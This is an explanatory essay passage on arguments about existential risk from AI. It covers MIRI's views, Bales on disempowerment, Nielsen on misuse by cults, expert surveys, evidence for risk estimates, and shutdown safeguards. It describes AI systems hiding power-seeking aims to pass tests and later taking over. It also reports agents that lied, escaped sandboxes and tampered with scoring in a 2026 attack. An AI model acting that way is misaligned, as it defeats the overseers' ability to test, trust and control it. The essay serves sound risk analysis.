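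### Is ignorance a reason for optimism?

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, is far more pessimistic. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't take aggressive action soon. They think it is impossible today to predict the details of what a superintelligence would do, but that this is no reason for optimism. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make its chance of winning 50%. MIRI thinks most goals a superintelligence might have would be incompatible with human life, so a good outcome is unlikely too.

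This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that not knowing what will happen makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. It doesn't by itself show that bad outcomes are more likely, because developers don't draw an AI system's goals at random. Suppose goals were drawn at random and only 1 in 100 was safe. If training and testing then kept every safe system and rejected 99% of the unsafe ones, about half of the remaining systems would be safe. If they rejected 99.9%, about 91% would be. In that case, the share of possible goals that are bad matters much less than how well developers can screen them out.

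MIRI doubts that tests could reveal whether an AI system wants power. A system that wanted power and understood its situation would behave well until it had a real chance of taking over. It would pass every test in which it had no such chance, just as a board game is a poor test of whether someone would abuse high office. MIRI's argument about motive depends mostly on this claim about testing, because the lottery comparison works only if the claim is true.

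In a separate argument about ability, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. Each scientist would do nearly 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but it expects them to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who can run only a few tests, and to prefer very small machines or microbes that they could build and try out quickly. They could also prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to work.

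Some readers who share many of MIRI's worries objected that *The Problem* assumes very fast progress. It claims that AI far outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon after. In chess, however, programs beat ordinary players decades before they beat the world champion. If AI systems about as capable as human experts exist for several years before far more capable ones, people could use those systems for safety research, study their failures and strengthen their own defences. One of these readers thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

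Defenders of MIRI's view replied that slow progress doesn't remove the most dangerous step. At some point AI systems would become able to take over, and people would have to rely on methods they had tested only on systems that couldn't. The critics accepted this but denied that the methods would probably fail. Engineers often use a machine in conditions somewhat different from those they tested it in, and it usually works, though this depends on what has changed.

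The critics are right that "different from before" doesn't mean "likely to fail". Their reply is weakest if a system is deliberately hiding its aims, because the important change is then that it no longer needs to hide them. More time would help people look for signs of such hiding, but only if weaker systems show those signs.

### Would people lose power if AI gained it?

Even if AI systems became very powerful, the argument would have another gap. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes *power to* do things from *power over* other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, but her patients gain too. Power to do things therefore needn't come at anyone's expense, whereas illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so an argument that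 moves from it to power over people is missing a step.

Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, unlike a basketball coach whose team has agreed to follow his instructions.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer get what they need to build good lives, such as food, shelter and friendships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity has little influence over how civilisation develops.

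An AI system would have a reason to dominate people if it needed their work or if they could interfere with its plans. Bales points out that a system would have both this reason and the ability to act on it only if its capabilities fell in a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system couldn't dominate anyone, and an extremely strong one might not need human workers or be threatened by human interference. Even a system in this zone might do better by trading with people than by attacking them, because they would fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

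People could be incapacitated without any such zone. A system that could always use more resources to pursue its goal might take the land and energy that people need, whether or not it cared what they did. Disenfranchisement could be milder. In one of Bales's examples, people keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Carlsmith assigned a 95% probability to his sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone who has Bales's example in mind might choose a much lower number than someone who is thinking of famine, so saying that people would be "disempowered" isn't enough to show that the outcome would be catastrophic.

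Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have goals with no natural limit and pursue power without restraint. He regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it. Many different routes share the condition that AI has unlimited goals, and without it most of them lead to something less than catastrophe.

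### What if the people in charge are the danger?

Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power that AI confers, whoever uses it, so he believes the dispute about runaway AI has distracted people. Sceptics find a machine takeover implausible, so they dismiss all existential risk from AI. Many people who do worry about it work on keeping AI under control, which wouldn't help if whoever controls it wanted to do harm.

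Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders made chemical weapons to bring about the apocalypse. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens at most, largely because its members weren't very good at carrying them out. A superintelligent adviser could make up for that lack of skill.

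This argument doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own, so it avoids Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. It relies instead on what Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that some cheap technology, easy to make and use, could destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and says that none is known. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of the normal ones. Scientists who had been working towards them publicly gave up the research because natural immune defences might not recognise the bacteria.

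If such a recipe existed, the risk would depend heavily on how many people could use it. Suppose each group with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one group used it that year would be 0.5% with five groups and 63% with 1,000.

Nielsen concludes that research on aligning AI can make matters worse. One method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots polite enough to become very successful products, and their success attracted money to the race for more capable systems. The same methods don't stop an army from training a system with different limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

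People could guard against misuse in other ways, such as controlling the equipment that makes DNA and checking what customers order. They have usually fixed the problems new technologies cause as they arose, but Nielsen doubts that governments could keep pace with AI.

Nielsen has shown that catastrophic risk doesn't depend on a machine takeover. But his argument replaces an unspecified route to takeover with a recipe for catastrophe that nobody can specify. It also doesn't support Ngo and colleagues' claim about power-seeking AI, and the two dangers can call for opposite measures. Restricting the most capable systems to a few organisations would keep cults from getting them, but it would make it easier for one of those organisations to seize power.

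### Why experts disagree

Published estimates of the existential risk from AI differ widely. MIRI's leaders put it above 90%, while LeCun has called the threat "preposterously ridiculous". Some people's own estimates vary too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, but has also said he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%.

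*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. They fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them.

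Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem on his own side. Most of the people he discussed these questions with were friends and colleagues who already worried about them, and he expected this to distort his judgment in ways he couldn't fully correct. The sceptics' case has had less scrutiny than it needs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any academic work that develops it systematically, although newspapers and websites often report it. The paper reconstructs several arguments, including that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a disaster. This is in effect a claim about Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, and it needs evidence that people would use those opportunities.

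The International AI Safety Report of 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, also describes opinion on loss of control as divided. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast arguments and traced such disagreements mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect. Nielsen adds that people differ in how much they trust reasoning from simple models. He compares the dispute to one in the early twentieth century, when the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about climate warming because they believed different simple models. Scientists didn't have satisfactory models until the 1950s and 1960s. Averaging today's estimates of AI risk probably isn't a good way to find out who is right, just as counting the scientists on each side wouldn't have been in 1910.

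### What evidence would change the estimate?

People can't observe an unspecified route, but they can observe whether its conditions are becoming more or less likely:

| Condition | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems seek power against people's wishes | They behave worse when they believe nobody is watching | They behave equally well when they have real opportunities to gain power |
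| Their goals are broad | They pursue aims that go far beyond the task and persist after it ends | They stop when the task is done, even if they could go on |
| People have little time to respond | AI goes from expert level to far beyond it within months | Expert-level systems exist for years without a large jump |
| People fail to correct problems | The same failure comes back in a less visible form | Repairs also prevent failures that developers hadn't seen |
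| People can't take power back | Essential services can no longer run without AI | Regular drills show that staff can switch it off and carry on |

A safety test is useful only to the extent that a dangerous system would fail it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system would seek power, and it then passes a test that safe systems always pass. The chance that it is power-seeking falls to 7% if a power-seeking system would pass 30% of the time, but only to 19% if a power-seeking system would pass 95% of the time. The better a dangerous system understands the test, the less likely it is to fail.

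Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that people should take it very seriously if AI agents tried to lie, break out of closed environments, get access without permission or interfere with how they were scored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did most of these things. By his standard, the incidents of 2026 are important evidence that current training methods don't reliably prevent such behaviour. They are much weaker evidence for his fifth premise, since people stopped the attack and it caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

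He also cautioned against assuming that such warnings would be enough. Competitors might continue development even if everyone knew about the problem, much as greenhouse gases have continued to accumulate since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Developers who penalise a system for lying might only teach it to avoid lies they can detect, and more capable systems might cause fewer visible incidents because they are better at predicting what people will notice. A long period without incidents after 2026 would therefore be reassuring only if people had independent reasons to think they would have noticed any.

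### Choosing safeguards without knowing the route

Completely blocking one of the ten routes lowers the danger only slightly, from 40% to 37% if the routes are independent and from 18.9% to 18.5% if they all share the condition with a 20% chance. In the second case, halving the chance of the condition halves the danger, to about 9%. Shared conditions are therefore usually the better target for prevention, and people can work on them by limiting what AI systems can access and keeping the ability to shut those systems down.

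Measures against a single route still make sense if that route is much more likely than the others or would do much more harm. They are also easier to check. A laboratory can place a test order to find out whether its supplier refuses to make dangerous DNA, but nobody can fully test whether a government could regain control from a superintelligence.

MIRI's main proposal is a general one, an "off switch" that governments would build for the most advanced AI. They would need to find out who is developing it, track the hardware, confine the work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. The switch would work against many routes to catastrophe, but not if the people in charge refused to use it or noticed the danger too late. It could also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that flood the internet with traffic. MIRI thinks governments should go further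 and stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to align it.

Thorstad objects to letting such concerns shape policy before anyone has given a strong enough argument for them. He points to the international summit on AI risk that the British prime minister convened in 2023 and to a bill on such risks that California's legislature passed. Attention and money that go to speculative dangers aren't available for poverty or global health. His demand for a stronger argument is fair, and insisting that a path to catastrophe must exist without being able to name one doesn't meet it.

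How strong the argument has to be depends on what action it is meant to justify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. If regulators treated AI the same way, a 1% chance of losing control of civilisation would be far too high, and they wouldn't need to know how it would happen. But engineers can estimate reactor risks from long records of how often pumps and valves fail, while Carlsmith's figures are one careful person's judgments. Drills for switching off an AI system cost little and would be useful in ordinary breakdowns, so even a small and uncertain risk can justify them. A worldwide ban could delay new medicines for years, so it would need far better evidence about the conditions that every route shares.
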